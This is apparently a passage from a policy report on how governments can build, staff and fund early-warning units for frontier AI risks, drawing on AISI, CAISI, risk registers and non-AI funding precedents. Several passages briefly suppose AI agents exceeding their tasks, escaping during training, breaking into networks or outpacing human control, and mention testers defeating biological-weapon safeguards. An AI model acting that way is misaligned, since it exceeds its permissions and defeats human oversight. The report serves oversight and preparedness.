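Scenarios are hard to prove wrong, and a minister can agree that all five futures are plausible and then do nothing about any of them. Each scenario should therefore include the first sign an outsider could observe if it were starting to happen, so that people know what to measure. For the scenario about open-source models, this might be a free model that breaks into a simulated network that only closed models could previously break into.

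Scanning needs few people and no legal powers. Two or three staff, for example, could read forums and research papers, talk to engineers and run a workshop each quarter. They would need protected time and permission to follow leads that usually turn up nothing. Whittlestone and Clark were sceptical of occasional expert meetings because, without continuous monitoring, governments may not know when to hold one. That is a good reason to combine scanning with monitoring, since scanners can use monitoring results to decide where to look more closely and can also find new things to monitor.

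Experts may also all make the same mistake, because they often read the same papers and know each other. A unit can reduce this risk by asking fraud investigators, teachers and nurses as well what has surprised them lately. Most of their answers will be about ordinary nuisances, but the first people to see a new kind of harm may know nothing about AI research.

### What risk registers leave out

In Britain, emerging AI risks are split between several existing risk registers, and each has gaps.

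Mengesha and colleagues reported that the National Security Risk Assessment looks two years ahead. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling rate, the length of hacking task a model can finish would grow about 34-fold in that time, so a risk could be too distant for one edition and already causing damage by the next. The assessment's likelihood floor of 1 in 100,000 a year is also a problem, because nobody can reliably tell whether a new AI risk falls above or below it.

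These limits make some sense because officials use the assessment to plan for emergencies, and a list of hundreds of speculative dangers would not help a fire service or a hospital. The limits become a problem when people treat a risk's absence from the list as evidence that the risk is small.

The public National Risk Register mentions AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- or long-term challenge. The government also covers AI in its separate Chronic Risks Analysis, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026). "Chronic" suits the gradual effects of AI on jobs but poorly describes an AI system that escapes human control over a weekend, which would need an emergency plan like those governments make for floods.

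When asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control, Jarvis did not say that it would. He pointed out that DSIT has its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios along with risks to defence, the economy and society. The government has therefore considered the risk, but a local emergency planner who relies on the national register may never come across it.

DSIT's Central AI Risk Function owns the AI register and works with the departments and regulators responsible for each risk. In early 2024, a minister said in an answer recorded on Parallel Parliament that the government would begin publishing the register that spring. It is unclear whether it did. Jarvis described the register's contents two years later without mentioning a published version. If the register is still private, researchers can't point out what it leaves out, and Parliament can't check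 whether anyone is responsible for each risk. Publishing a version without the sensitive details would solve most of these problems.

The Central AI Risk Function also has a newer source of information. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September, encourages departments to log risks from the AI they use and share the log with the function. The function is also preparing common scenarios and tracing their causes. If enough departments take part, it could notice that several depend on the same faulty product. But sharing is voluntary, and a department may prefer not to disclose an embarrassing problem.

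The toolkit's scoring system would work badly for early warning. Staff score a risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A catastrophe with less than a 5% chance of happening scores 5 (1 × 5), while a minor problem that is likely to happen scores 8 (4 × 2) and so ranks higher. A 4% chance and a 1-in-100,000 chance also get the same likelihood score, although the first is 4,000 times higher. This may not matter much for the office software and chatbots that the toolkit is mainly for. But if the Central AI Risk Function ranks shared risks by these scores, it should look separately at every risk with an impact score of 5.

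Even a well-designed register mostly lists risks that someone has already thought of. An early-warning unit should therefore keep its own watch list, where it can record risks of any probability and signs that nobody can yet explain.

### A watch list

The indicators listed below are suggestions for Britain. Each could change before serious harm occurs, and each has a proposed owner that could plausibly collect the data. Some of these bodies would need extra money or new powers.

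AISI would own five of the nine indicators, which suits its expertise, but a pause like the one in 2026 could stop several measurements at once. The unit should therefore arrange for a partner such as CAISSI to repeat the most important tests if necessary. The fourth indicator reflects the view in *The Closing Window* that governments should know about systems able to automate AI research before developers finish building them. It will be the hardest to measure, because each company may count automation differently.

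The unit should review the list twice a year and replace any test that the best models always pass. It should also check whether anyone has used each indicator in the past year. If not, the staff time it takes would probably be better spent on scanning.

| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of hacking task that models finish 80% of the time, and steps completed on the hardest simulated network | AISI tests | Each major model | AISI |
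| Months by which open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking | AISI tests | Quarterly | AISI, with the NCSC |
| Expert hours needed to get past safeguards on biological weapons | AISI's attempts to defeat safeguards | Each major model | AISI |
| Share of AI research that developers have automated | Developers' reports | Quarterly | AISI |
| Incidents and near misses in which agents went beyond their task | Developers, testers and whistleblowers | Monthly | Central AI Risk Function |
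| Unusual combinations of complaint codes, and complaints that fit no code | Ofcom, the FCA and the data protection and equality regulators | Monthly | Ofcom, for all four |
| Share of new financial tools that let agents move money | Public software listings | Monthly | FCA |
| Share of adults who use AI for emotional support every day | National survey | Twice a year | AISI's Societal Resilience Team |
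| Signs that fit none of the other indicators | Forums, research papers and conversations with front-line staff | Weekly | Scanning team |

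## Placing and staffing the unit so that a crisis does not absorb it

Where a government places the people who keep such a watch list affects what they hear and how easily a manager can temporarily reassign them when something goes wrong.

### Three places to put the unit

A government can put the unit inside the body that handles incidents, make it a separate unit in the same department, or create an independent office with its own legal basis.

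| Placement | Information | Influence | Protection | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the incident body | Hears about new cases the same day | Strong on current cases, weak on anything further off | Weak, because one manager controls both kinds of work | All the posts are filled, but every note concerns the latest incident |
| Separate unit, same department | Good if the incident team has to share its files | Good, through a shared minister | Moderate, because a second manager can refuse a loan but the minister can overrule both | Reports stop appearing, or the top job stays empty for months |
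| Independent office | Poor unless the law gives it access | Depends on publicity and on Parliament | Strong | It learns about incidents from the press, and ministers don't reply to its reports |

Absorption is hardest to spot in the first placement, because the headcount doesn't change. One way to check for it is to count the unit's notes from the past year that dealt with a risk on which nobody had an open case. If there were none, the scanners are working as extra caseworkers.

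The second placement works only if the head of early warning has the same rank as the head of incidents, because a more junior manager who refuses to lend staff during an emergency will probably be overruled.

An independent office can say no to a minister, but officials tend to share less with outsiders who might publish what they learn. A legal right to see incident reports would help, and so would posting one or two of the office's staff to the incident team. An independent office also has to do its own personnel, legal and security work, which takes up a larger share of a small staff. If that work takes five posts whatever the size of the office (an illustrative figure), an office of 12 has seven people left to look for risks, while an office of 60 has 55.

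Research on a related choice is also inconclusive. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) cites a study of public bodies adopting AI, some of which set up separate data teams while others integrated the work. Each arrangement had its own barriers. This is weak evidence because adopting AI is a different job from watching for its dangers.

For most governments, a separate unit in the same department seems the best place to start, as long as its head has a fixed term and a right to publish. CAISSI and AISI are both placed roughly this way, and their experience in 2026 suggests that the fixed term and the right to publish matter at least as much as the placement.

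### CAISSI's year

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISSI's director. The White House removed Burns four days later, according to Transformer. Accounts differ on whether Burns was fired or asked to resign. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attribute the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

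Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Donald Trump's first term, took over the same month and resigned in July. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the Commerce Department gave no reason. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of the centre. Raman was still doing both jobs in November, so the centre had gone months without a full-time head.

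The centre had meanwhile lost its public role. In May White House officials told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order meant to give the government a better view of models before release. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times) that some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and allies for more say over testing. Some were also annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did.

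Testing continued inside government. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November they had still not resumed.

The reporting line changed more gradually. Around April, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November ABC News carried an AP report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

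Critics see a loss of independence and fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. In the same AP report on ABC News, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, the change would also narrow the range of risks the centre looks for.

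Others think that staff close to the president will have more influence, and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre had little influence to lose. For example, its tests seem to have barely affected the decision on Anthropic's Mythos. A finding that reaches the right official in an hour may also do more good than a public report a month later.

Both readings could be right. The centre may now have a better chance of persuading a few officials, while everyone else can no longer learn from its findings or check them. This looks like a bad trade for early warning. Hospitals, banks and foreign governments can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard about, and nobody outside the White House can tell whether an official has softened a warning. An informal arrangement makes this worse, since there may be no written rule on who can change a report. The case that the centre has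 gained influence would be much stronger if the administration could point to a release it delayed or changed because of the centre's tests.

Influence of this kind also depends on particular people. On 19 November, less than two weeks after the report of the informal line, officials announced that Cairncross was leaving. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* (Hindustan Times) named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the successor. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) described the appointment as acting. It is unclear whether Davies has taken over Cairncross's part in managing the centre.

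This differs from the absorption that happens when managers put scanners on casework, because the centre's testers kept testing. But powerful new models made their work important enough that several officials wanted control of it, and limits on lending staff would not have prevented that.

### AISI and the proposed regulator

AISI moved closer to the top of government in the same year. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, he abolished DSIT, the ministry AISI belonged to. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over responsibility for AISI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*.

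Moves like this are expensive and can drive staff away. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront and much more in lost productivity. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. A large ministry can replace them, but a team with only two people who understand biological risks could lose half of that expertise if one resigns.

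AISI seems to have gained influence. In September Jade Leung became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which drives AI strategy from the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This gives AISI a direct route to ministers, but it also means that a crisis will immediately take up the time of one of its leaders.

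Speaking to a committee of MPs on 30 November, Burnham quoted a letter from AISI. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned about the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon.

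Both testing bodies moved closer to their country's leader, but one leader asked for publication while the other's officials stopped it. The wishes of the people in charge seem to have mattered more than how close the bodies were to the leader. AISI would be in a weak position if a future prime minister opposed publication, because no law sets out its role.

Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on three recent models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre, which is one sign of how the two bodies differed before these moves were complete. But AISI had more than three times as many staff, and the American centre may have reported flaws that the companies did not mention.

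On 18 November the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a new regulator separate from AISI and an AI safety and security bill in the next session of Parliament. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), points out that AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents.

Under the proposal, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

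This would take some pressure off early warning. If an agent escaped during training, the regulator would investigate and argue with the company's lawyers, while AISI's testers could mostly carry on. Developers may also speak more freely to testers who can't fine them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also opposed turning AISI into a regulator and recommended an independent arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run day to day.

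A separate regulator would still need people who understand frontier models, and AISI is the obvious place to recruit them. The regulator would also ask AISI for technical evidence most urgently in a crisis, and those requests could take up its staff's time. The bill should therefore let AISI refuse or delay some requests. It should also require the regulator to pass on incident reports immediately, because otherwise AISI will know less about failures than the regulator it advises.

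### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

A unit that can't fill its posts is vulnerable wherever the government places it, and even AISI pays far less than AI companies. Kratsios told Congress in July that government testing bodies should attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. People would serve for a fixed period and could then return to better-paid work.

Fixed-term tours work well for model testers, because someone who left a company last year knows how it builds its models. They work less well for scanners, who have to remember what was normal three years ago to recognise what is new. Turnover also uses up working time. Suppose a unit of 12 hires people for two years each, and newcomers need four months to become useful (illustrative figures). The unit replaces six people a year and loses 24 of its 144 person-months, or a sixth. With four-year tours,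 it would lose a twelfth. It might make sense to give testers short tours and most scanners permanent posts.

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, describes obstacles other than pay in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. Security clearance is slow, and can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. Wallich also thinks standard interview panels and anonymous applications can make rare technical talent harder to spot. But hiding names guards against bias, so it would be better to keep that rule and ask candidates for a sample of relevant work. AISI has piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring while keeping interviews and oversight.

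The EU's AI Office has less freedom over pay. Common staff rules set salaries by grade across the EU institutions, so the office can't simply match a company's offer. The packages are better than the basic salaries suggest, since staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax and many who move from another country get an extra allowance. But they don't include shares in a fast-growing company. The office has also hired technical specialists as contract staff, who normally have to leave after six years at most. Six years is long enough for most testers, but scanners have to leave just when their memory is most useful.

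The unit can also get specialists through secondments, in which an employer lends someone and usually takes them back. EU countries lend officials to the Commission and keep paying their salaries. A US scheme lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profit bodies for two years, with up to two more if both sides agree, but it does not cover companies.

A specialist on loan from an AI company knows things that nobody in government knows, but may be reluctant to criticise a future employer. Governments that lend staff also have interests, so an official from a country with one leading AI company might hesitate to report a serious fault in that company's models.

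A recent British dispute raises similar questions, although it did not involve a secondment. Matt Clifford, who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. The MP Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked the AI minister what would stop commercially valuable information from being shared, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions.

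Staff on loan from an AI company should not test their employer's models or see its competitors' secrets. Since only a handful of companies build frontier models, these two rules exclude loaned staff from most of the testing, though they could still design tests for others to run. Universities and national laboratories are better sources of testers, provided the unit first checks each candidate's consulting work and shareholdings.

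Suspicion of company ties can go too far. CAISSI may have lost a well-qualified director because Burns had worked at Anthropic. Written conflict-of-interest rules also help with this, because candidates can see in advance which ties are acceptable and ministers have less room to object to a particular company.

### Rules for a surge

Some emergencies do need the early-warning staff. If a rogue agent gets into a hospital network, it would be hard to defend keeping the only person who understands the model on forum monitoring. The unit therefore needs rules that let it lend staff within limits. It needs them in place before an emergency, when nobody yet knows whose work the loans will interrupt.

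The most important rule is to name staff who can't be reassigned in a crisis. They should include the people who do the scanning and the most important repeated measurements, and each should have a deputy. The named staff can spend up to an hour answering a colleague's question, but they keep their normal work. Only the head of the department should be able to override this rule, in writing and for no more than two weeks.

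Everyone else can go on loan for a fixed time, such as six weeks. They then return automatically unless the head of early warning agrees to one extension. Without an end date, a loan tends to last until the incident team is ready to give the person back, which may never happen. Nobody should be eligible for another loan for six months after returning, or managers will send the same helpful person every time.

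The ten-person body lost 12 of its 60 person-months of early warning to one incident. If two of its five early-warning staff had been on the protected list and the other three had joined the incident team for six weeks, it would have lost 4.5 person-months, and two people would have kept scanning throughout. The incident team would have had to find the other 7.5 person-months of help elsewhere.

Some of the extra staff for a crisis can come from a reserve list of outside experts. The unit should agree contracts and daily rates with them in advance, check for conflicts of interest and start security clearance, which can take longer than the emergency. It should also prepare unclassified tasks for experts who can't get clearance. Once a year, someone should phone everyone on the list to ask who could start within two days, and the unit should count only those people as its reserve.

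Civil servants in other departments can help too. Wallich and a colleague at AISI developed training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 of them. Few will be able to analyse a model, but some could brief ministers, keep records and answer routine questions, which take up a lot of specialists' time in a crisis.

Finally, someone should write down what the unit stops doing. An entry might read: "Forum reading stopped on 3 March at the request of the incident director. Nobody is checking for new voice-cloning tools. Forum reading will restart on 14 April." The person who asked to borrow the staff should sign the entry, so that they see what the loan interrupts as well as its benefit. The scanners can then use the entry to find which weeks to go back and check. After a few years, such entries would provide direct evidence, now missing, of how much early warning governments lose to incidents.

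A department could obey these rules and still give the protected staff more and more small requests, each too short to count as a loan. The unit should log the hours spent on those requests as well.

### Keeping some time free

Loans are less necessary if the specialists aren't already fully occupied. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate of how much spare time matters:

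W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × S

Here ρ is the share of time that a team is busy, S is the average length of a job and W is the average wait before the team starts a new job. If the team is busy 80% of the time, a new job waits an average of four job lengths, because 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. At 95%, the average wait is 19 job lengths.

As an illustration, suppose a test takes two working days on average and developers give the team access to each new model ten working days before release.

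| Share of time busy | Average wait, in job lengths | Average wait, in working days | Tests that finish too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 37% |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 61% |
| 95% | 19 | 38 | 78% |

The model assumes that the team works on one job at a time, in order of arrival. Jobs arrive independently at a steady average rate, and many are short while a few are very long. Nobody withdraws a request, and the pattern lasts long enough for the average to settle.

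Most of these assumptions don't hold for real teams. If every test took exactly two days, the waits would be half as long. If models arrived in clusters, as they do when companies copy each other's release dates, the waits would be longer. If five specialists could all do each other's work, the waits would fall to about 0.6 job lengths when the team is busy 80% of the time and 3.5 when it is busy 95% of the time. But AI specialists are rarely interchangeable. A virologist, for example, can't take over an investigation of a hacked network.

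When urgent work takes priority, most of the delay falls on early warning work. If half of a team's jobs are urgent and go to the front of the queue, then when the team is busy 80% of the time, urgent jobs wait 1.3 times the average job length and the others wait 6.7 times. When the team is busy 95% of the time, those waits rise to 1.8 and 36. A manager who watches only the urgent jobs would hardly notice the change, even though the other jobs would be waiting more than five times as long.

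A surge also breaks the assumption of a steady rate, so it needs a separate calculation. If for three months a team receives 20% more work than it can do, it builds up a backlog of 0.6 months' work. A team that is normally 80% busy can clear that backlog in three months. A team that is normally 95% busy needs a year, and another incident may well happen before it finishes.

The usual objection to spare capacity is that it looks like waste. Seventeen specialists who are 95% busy could do the work of 20 who are 80% busy, so a finance ministry could reasonably ask why the unit needs the other three. In a year without incidents, the unit may have no convincing answer. The objection is even stronger where work can wait without harm, or where the team is large and people can cover for each other.

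Specialists can use the spare fifth of their time to write replacements for tests that the best models already pass, or to learn enough of a colleague's subject to cover for them. They can drop this work for a month without losing much. Horizon scanning belongs in the other 80%, with its own named staff, because every surge would stop it if it were done in spare time. To defend the spare fifth, the unit can log when it started each urgent test and compare those dates with the models' release dates.

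## Securing money that lasts

If a scanner needs three years to learn what is normal, a government gains little by funding the post for one year. Governments can pay for early warning in several ways, which differ mainly in who can take the money back and how quickly. Most have a track record in other fields, such as wildfires, floods and medicines.

### Settlements for several years

Britain funds AISI mainly through spending reviews, in which the Treasury agrees departments' budgets for several years at once. AISI's predecessor, a government taskforce, started with £100 million in 2023. The 2025 review provided £240 million. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists another £120 million in the package of 24 October 2026.

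When AISI knows its budget years ahead, it can offer staff long contracts, reserve computing power and start work that takes a long time to produce results. The simulated network that OpenAI's models broke into took five months to build, and few managers would begin a project like that halfway through a one-year budget.

A settlement is only a plan, though, and a new government can change it. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. The following June they announced up to £750 million for a supercomputer there. An early-warning team probably couldn't survive a ten-month gap as a building project can, because its staff would have found other jobs. AISI survived the change of government and got more money in 2025, which suggests that political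 support protected it at least as much as the form of its funding did.

Ministers can also move money around within a department unless the Treasury has ring-fenced it, meaning reserved it for one purpose. A ring-fence around AISI's whole budget would stop its parent department from spending the money elsewhere, but AISI's managers could still spend it all on model tests and incidents. To prevent that, the settlement would need a second, smaller ring-fence, such as £4 million a year that AISI may spend only on horizon scanning.

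AISI could also lose staff as a settlement nears its end. If they don't know by mid-2028 what will happen after March 2029, those with the best outside offers will leave first. The Treasury could avoid this by confirming one more year of the scanning budget every year, so that the team always knows its funding for at least the next two years.

### Yearly votes in Congress

In the US, Congress votes on CAISI's money every year. It provided $10 million for each of the fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and "up to" $10 million for 2026. The 2026 figure is a ceiling, so the Commerce Department could legally spend less on the centre.

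The centre has about $15 million this year, including part of a $10 million loan spread over two years, as Transformer reported. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which exists to help agencies replace old computer systems. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), the fund's managers have preferred full repayment since May 2025, though they may accept less for urgent projects. If the centre had to repay the full loan over five years (an illustrative term), it would lose $2 million a year, a fifth of its appropriation.

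The centre also cannot rely on borrowing from the fund again. The fund received $1 billion in 2021, but Congress took back $100 million in fiscal 2024 and provided only $5 million in 2026. A loan is a reasonable way to buy equipment that will save money later, but a poor way to pay testers, who will cost just as much when the loan runs out.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill now before Congress, would establish the centre in law. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wanted $100 million, but according to Transformer, a House rule bars bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove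 a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew it.

The bill would authorise money but not provide it, so Congress could still appropriate $10 million, or nothing, in any of those six years. Its main benefit would be to make the centre harder for a commerce secretary to close.

In April, the Trump administration asked for much more for the centre for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. The request would raise the centre's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $5 million of the increase was for research and publishing evaluations of frontier models. In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing.

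The same request proposed cutting the budget of NIST, the centre's parent agency, by 54%. That cut is smaller than it looks, because the 2026 budget included $662 million for projects that members of Congress had picked, as Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *House panel reins in Trump’s proposed cuts to science funding*. Without those projects, the administration's proposed cut is about 28%, and the House's is roughly 14%. Even the smaller cut could affect the centre if it relies on NIST for services such as recruitment and legal advice.

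So far the centre has received none of the increase. Congress had passed no regular spending bills by the start of fiscal year 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) describes a stopgap law that funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. CAISSI is probably in the same position, since Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still gave its allocation as $10 million in November. Stopgap laws usually bar agencies from starting new activities. If Congress agreed to the full $27 million in March, the centre would have only six months to recruit 34 people and spend the money.

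Yearly votes do have advantages, because they let Congress respond to new evidence within months and restrict how an agency uses the money. MeriTalk reported that the 2026 deal barred agencies from moving funds without congressional approval if this would cut a programme's staff or budget by more than 5%. How much this protects CAISSI depends on what counts as a programme. If the centre counts as one, officials could take only $500,000 from it without approval. If the programme is all of NIST's AI research, which received $55 million, they could take $2.75 million from the centre alone, more than a quarter of its appropriation. A rule protecting money for scanning should therefore name the scanning team, because a rule that covers a larger budget may still allow large cuts to the team.

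### A separate reserve for crises

The US Forest Service manages the national forests and fights fires in them. Firefighting grew from 16% of its budget in 1995 to more than half in 2015. From 1998 to 2015, the number of staff doing other work fell from about 18,000 to fewer than 11,000, while the number working on fires more than doubled.

Two things caused this. Congress based the firefighting budget on the average cost of the previous ten years. As fires became more expensive, that average rose, and because the agency's total budget did not keep up, less money was left for other work. The average also lagged behind the real cost. If costs rise by 7% every year (an illustrative rate), the average of the previous ten years covers only about 70% of this year's bill.

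The Forest Service covered the shortfall by taking money from other programmes in the middle of the year, a practice called fire borrowing. Some of it came from the budget for thinning forests and burning undergrowth, which make later fires easier to control. Congress's auditors found in 2004 that the Forest Service and the Interior Department had together transferred more than $2.7 billion over five years, and that Congress had repaid about 80% of it. Even full repayment would not have undone the damage, because a planned burn needs the right season and weather, and a crew that misses them may have to wait a year. Similarly, if AISI misses a test before a model's release, later funding can't restore that chance.

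A 2018 law dealt with both causes. From fiscal 2020 it froze the regular firefighting budget at about its 2015 level, so the rising average stopped taking money from other programmes. It also allowed a reserve of $2.25 billion, rising to $2.95 billion in 2027, that the two agencies could use when their regular firefighting money ran out. The reserve did not count towards government spending limits, so Congress could fund it without cutting something else.

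Fire borrowing largely stopped, even though the two agencies spent about $4.4 billion fighting fires in 2021, a record at the time. In 2023 the Forest Service reduced flammable vegetation on a record 4.3 million acres. A 2021 infrastructure law was also paying for that work by then, so it is hard to say how much the reserve contributed.

The reserve did not guarantee money for anything else. In September 2024 the Forest Service announced that it would hire no seasonal staff except firefighters for the following year, because it expected a tight budget. Congress can stop emergencies from consuming the prevention budget and still make that budget too small. The 2018 law provided for the reserve only through fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, so it will lapse unless Congress extends it.

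A government could create a similar reserve for AI incidents. The Treasury would hold the money, and an incident body could draw on it once its costs exceeded its normal budget by, say, 10%. Having to cover that first 10% itself would discourage the body from treating every busy month as an emergency. The rules should also forbid the body from taking early-warning money while the reserve has money left.

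A fire agency with extra money can hire crews and aircraft from contractors, but few contractors can investigate a rogue AI agent. An AI reserve would therefore work best if it paid for outside experts under contracts the government had already agreed. If those experts don't exist, the incident body will still have to borrow tools from others, even with plenty of money.

### A fixed share for prevention

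A set-aside ties the prevention budget to another budget, so that both grow together. Another US law from 2018 lets the president do this after each major disaster, by setting aside an amount equal to 6% of the estimated grants for relief and rebuilding to reduce damage from future disasters. If a hurricane led to $10 billion in such grants, prevention could get $600 million. The 6% comes on top of the grants, so it doesn't reduce aid to victims.

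The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) spends this money through its Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme. In April 2025 FEMA cancelled the programme, calling it "wasteful and ineffective". The cancellation halted roughly $3.6 billion for nearly 700 projects, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026).

More than 20 states sued in July, and on 11 December federal judge Richard Stearns ruled the cancellation unlawful. Stearns wrote that the law entitles states to "a certain measure of funding for mitigation projects each fiscal year". But the states had not asked the court to order any specific grant or to stop FEMA from replacing the programme with a different one, as NJ Spotlight News' *Will NJ towns get disputed federal funds to prep for weather disasters?* (2025) pointed out.

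By the February 2026 deadline, FEMA had neither appealed nor restored the money. Grist's *Federal program that helps cities prep for disaster stays frozen* (2026) reported that the homeland security secretary also had to personally approve any FEMA expense above $100,000. In March Stearns ordered FEMA to act, and on 25 March the agency opened applications for $1 billion. The new rules ended funding for hazard mitigation planning, the part of the programme that most resembled early warning.

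States had 120 days to apply, until late July. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) reports that Congress's auditors found review times of seven to nine months and an 11-month period when FEMA awarded nothing. If reviews of the new applications take as long, FEMA will approve them between late February and late April 2027. A town that needed a flood wall will then have waited about two years since FEMA cancelled the programme, even though the states won in court.

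An AI set-aside would be even harder to defend in court. The states could show that they had lost money for particular projects, but if a minister quietly stopped funding a scanning team, the people its warnings might have helped would not know who they were and would probably have no right to sue. A better protection would be to pay the team automatically at the start of each year and require the minister to tell Parliament before withholding any money.

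### A 5% rule for AI

Three of the British budget lines announced in October 2026, totalling £170 million, mainly fund defence or response: £60 million for the Cyber Shield, £70 million for the vulnerability centre and £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit. A rule that set aside 5% of that total for horizon scanning, for example, would provide £8.5 million.

But if the £170 million has to last three years, the rule would yield only about £2.8 million a year. The percentage is also arbitrary, so a government still has to work out how much scanning is worth paying for and choose a percentage that produces roughly that amount.

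It also has to decide whether to add the 5% to the three existing budgets or take it out of them. Taking it out would leave the agentic unit alone with £2 million less, enough to pay perhaps a dozen incident-response specialists. Adding it, as the FEMA rule does, would avoid that loss but cost the Treasury £8.5 million.

Officials could obey the rule without providing anything new. The table shows how relabelling could use up the whole sum in three steps. The figures for the last two steps are invented.

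| What officials do | New money for scanning |
|---|---|
| Apply the rule as intended, to £170m | £8.5m |
| Reclassify the £70m vulnerability centre as monitoring, so that the rule applies to only £100m | £5m |
| Count £3m of the centre's existing network checks as horizon scanning | £2m |
| Cut the scanning team's ordinary budget by £2m | £0 |

On paper, the government would still put 5% of its reactive and defensive spending into scanning. No one would have to lie at any step, because the vulnerability centre is hard to classify.

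Each step needs its own safeguard. The rule should name the budget lines it applies to and keep that list fixed until the next spending review. It should count only the cost of named staff who spend at least four days a week looking for risks that nobody is measuring yet. It should also require the government to keep the team's ordinary budget at its previous level, adjusted for inflation. The National Audit Office, which checks government accounts for Parliament, could then compare the list of staff with what they produced.

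Another drawback of a fixed percentage is that the scanning budget falls when reactive spending falls. If good warnings prevented incidents and reactive spending halved to £85 million, the rule would provide only £4.25 million, and the team would have to dismiss people because its work had succeeded. A minimum budget, such as £6 million, would prevent this. Basing the percentage on a three-year average of reactive spending would also help, because a team can't sensibly change its staffing after every bad or quiet year.

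### Charging the companies

A levy makes an industry pay for the public work that its products require. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Office of Financial Research to look for threats to the whole financial system, so the office is one of the closest existing models for an AI early-warning unit. The largest banks fund it through fees, so Congress doesn't need to vote on its funding each year.

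The fees did not protect the office from the government. It is part of the Treasury Department, and its director sets the budget in consultation with the treasury secretary. In 2018 the first Trump administration cut its budget by about a quarter and laid off around 40 staff, although the banks could easily have kept paying. In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to abolish the office through a budget bill, but the Senate's adviser on procedure ruled that the provision did not belong in the bill. A levy can free a unit from yearly budget votes, but it doesn't help much if a minister can decide how much to collect.

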